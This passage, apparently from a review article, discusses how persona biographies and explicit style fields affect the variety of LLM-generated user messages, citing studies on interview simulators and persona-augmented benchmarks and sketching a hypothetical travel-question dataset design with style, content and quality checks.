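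Kim and Jurgens also asked an eight-billion-parameter model to read answers and try to describe the style instruction behind them. Its descriptions matched the real instructions less well than randomly drawn instructions did. Developers who want to fill in style fields from real messages therefore have reason to be wary of a small model's descriptions, and may do better to count features such as missing full stops directly where they can.

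### Talkative and terse travellers

Even one well-chosen persona field can have a large effect. In *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems*, GPT-4o generated 100 personas from ten hand-written examples, then played each one in a Japanese interview about travel. Making half of the personas elaborate speakers and half direct ones raised the standard deviation of utterance length from 7.0 to 18.2 words. The persona and the conversation history shared one prompt template, so the experiment did not compare different placements of the persona.

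The published averages show where the added spread came from. The elaborate personas averaged 50.7 words per utterance with a standard deviation of 13.9, and the direct ones averaged 21.3 with a standard deviation of 5.7. For two groups of equal size, the variances add up as follows:

total variance = (13.9² + 5.7²)/2 + ((50.7 − 21.3)/2)² = 113 + 216 = 329

The square root is 18.1, which matches the reported 18.2 apart from rounding. So the difference between the two groups accounts for about two-thirds of the variance.

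The wording did not become more varied to the same extent. The ratio of different words to total words fell from 0.382 to 0.344, which the researchers attribute to stock phrases in the elaborate answers. But the interviews also contained 26% more words, which tends to lower this ratio. MTLD, a measure designed to be less sensitive to length, barely changed, from 51.4 without the field to 51.7 with it.

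A field for whether the person treated the interviewer as a human or as a tool had almost no effect, with a standard deviation of 7.2. "Speaks concisely" specifies what a model should do in the next sentence, whereas "views the system as an object" leaves more to interpretation. The elaborate personas also drifted into small talk, and the interviewer often failed to collect the information it needed. This was useful for testing the interviewer, but it shows that a style field can also change content.

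### Biographies without style rules

In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) chose not to give models style rules, arguing that a style guide limits how varied the text can become and that a model should infer the style from a fuller description of the person. They took 100 personas from Persona Hub and added one attribute at a time, such as "teenager", "Spanish native speaker" or "less than high school-educated", to produce 1,200 personas. Two models then rewrote test questions as each persona would phrase them. The system prompt prohibited adding information, and a separate check removed versions that no longer contained the answer.

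The questions rewritten with biographies had a higher share of distinct word sequences than the originals (0.84 against 0.75), so biographies can make wording more varied without explicit rules. The researchers also had a model rewrite the questions in standard American English, which is a good control, but the 0.75 is for the original questions, so some of the increase could come from rewriting itself.

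In their results, the added attribute affected test scores more than the underlying persona did. Of the 14 personas with consistently poor scores, nine had less than a high-school education and four were elderly. The low-scoring questions had simpler sentences and more expressions of uncertainty, habits the model inferred from the personas. For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy on common-sense questions was 78% with the best-scoring group of personas and 73% with the worst.

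This is compatible with the PersonaFactory results. A model given only a biography may choose a style that reflects a stereotype of people with little schooling. Adding a style field can give an elderly persona with little schooling long, confident sentences instead.

### A design for travel questions

Suppose a developer wants varied questions for training or testing a travel assistant, with native-speaker and tourist personas. One hypothetical design, which nobody has run, keeps biography and style separate by pairing every biography with every style.

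| Layer | Field | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | Person | Nurse, 34, Busan | Retired teacher, 61, Leeds |
| Biography | Languages | Native Korean speaker, uses English at work | Native English speaker, some French |
| Biography | Travel | Second trip abroad | Has visited 40 countries, prefers trains |
| Style | Length | One short line | Three or four full sentences |
| Style | Typing | Lowercase, no final full stop | Standard capitals and punctuation |
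| Style | Greeting | None | Opens with "Hello", ends with thanks |

Pairing each of two biographies with each of two styles gives four profiles, so a nurse appears as both a terse writer and an elaborate one. PersonaFactory derives style from background, which makes the effects of style and background harder to separate. Language mixing needs its own field, so that some Korean-speaking personas use Korean words in their English and others do not.

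In the first part of the dataset, a model rewrites 800 requests from real travellers under four conditions: no persona, biography only, style fields only, and both. It rewrites each request four times per condition. In the persona conditions, it uses two profiles twice each, so the developer can measure variety within and between profiles separately. This gives 12,800 rewrites, plus the originals for comparison. The developer puts the profile in the user's message, and repeats a fifth of the requests with it in the system prompt.

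The original message might be "Could you plan three days in Lisbon for under €300, without museums?" A terse rewrite is "3 days lisbon under €300, no museums. what should i do". If the rewriter follows its instructions, the nurse and teacher personas should lead to similar terse messages, because neither biography changes the request. A version that also asks for kimchi as good as Busan's fails the content check, even if it sounds natural.

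Biographies are more useful in the second part, where each persona asks a new question about a given city. The nurse might ask whether restaurants accept a Korean bank card, and the teacher might ask about night trains. Abbasiantaeb and her colleagues' results suggest that the model should apply the style fields as it writes the question. This part uses the same four conditions, with equal numbers of questions in each.

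The checks cover style, content and quality separately:

- **Style.** Software compares capital letters, final punctuation, emoji and length with both the assigned fields and a separate sample of real travellers' messages. It also measures distances in a style embedding within and between profiles, using equal numbers of texts of similar length and language.
- **Content.** For rewrites, a judge that can't see the persona checks dates, budgets and exclusions against the original and marks anything added or missing. People check a sample of its decisions. For new questions, the developer counts the effective number of ideas in each condition.
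- **Quality.** Fluent speakers rate whether a real person might have typed each message, with real messages mixed in. For Korean words in English sentences, the raters need to know both languages.

The margin of error depends more on the number of original requests than on the number of rewrites. If 95% of rewrites preserve the original request, and all four rewrites of a request tend to succeed or fail together, 200 requests give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the 3.7-point loss in PersonaFactory's comparison. With 800 requests, the margin is about 1.5 points.

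If the text is meant as training data, the developer then trains the same small model on each version and tests it on messages from real travellers that were not used to build the dataset. The replies must be handled the same way in every condition, because differences between them could hide the effect of the messages. If style fields produce more varied messages but no better results than plain paraphrases, the developer can use the paraphrases and avoid the risk that style fields will change the requests.
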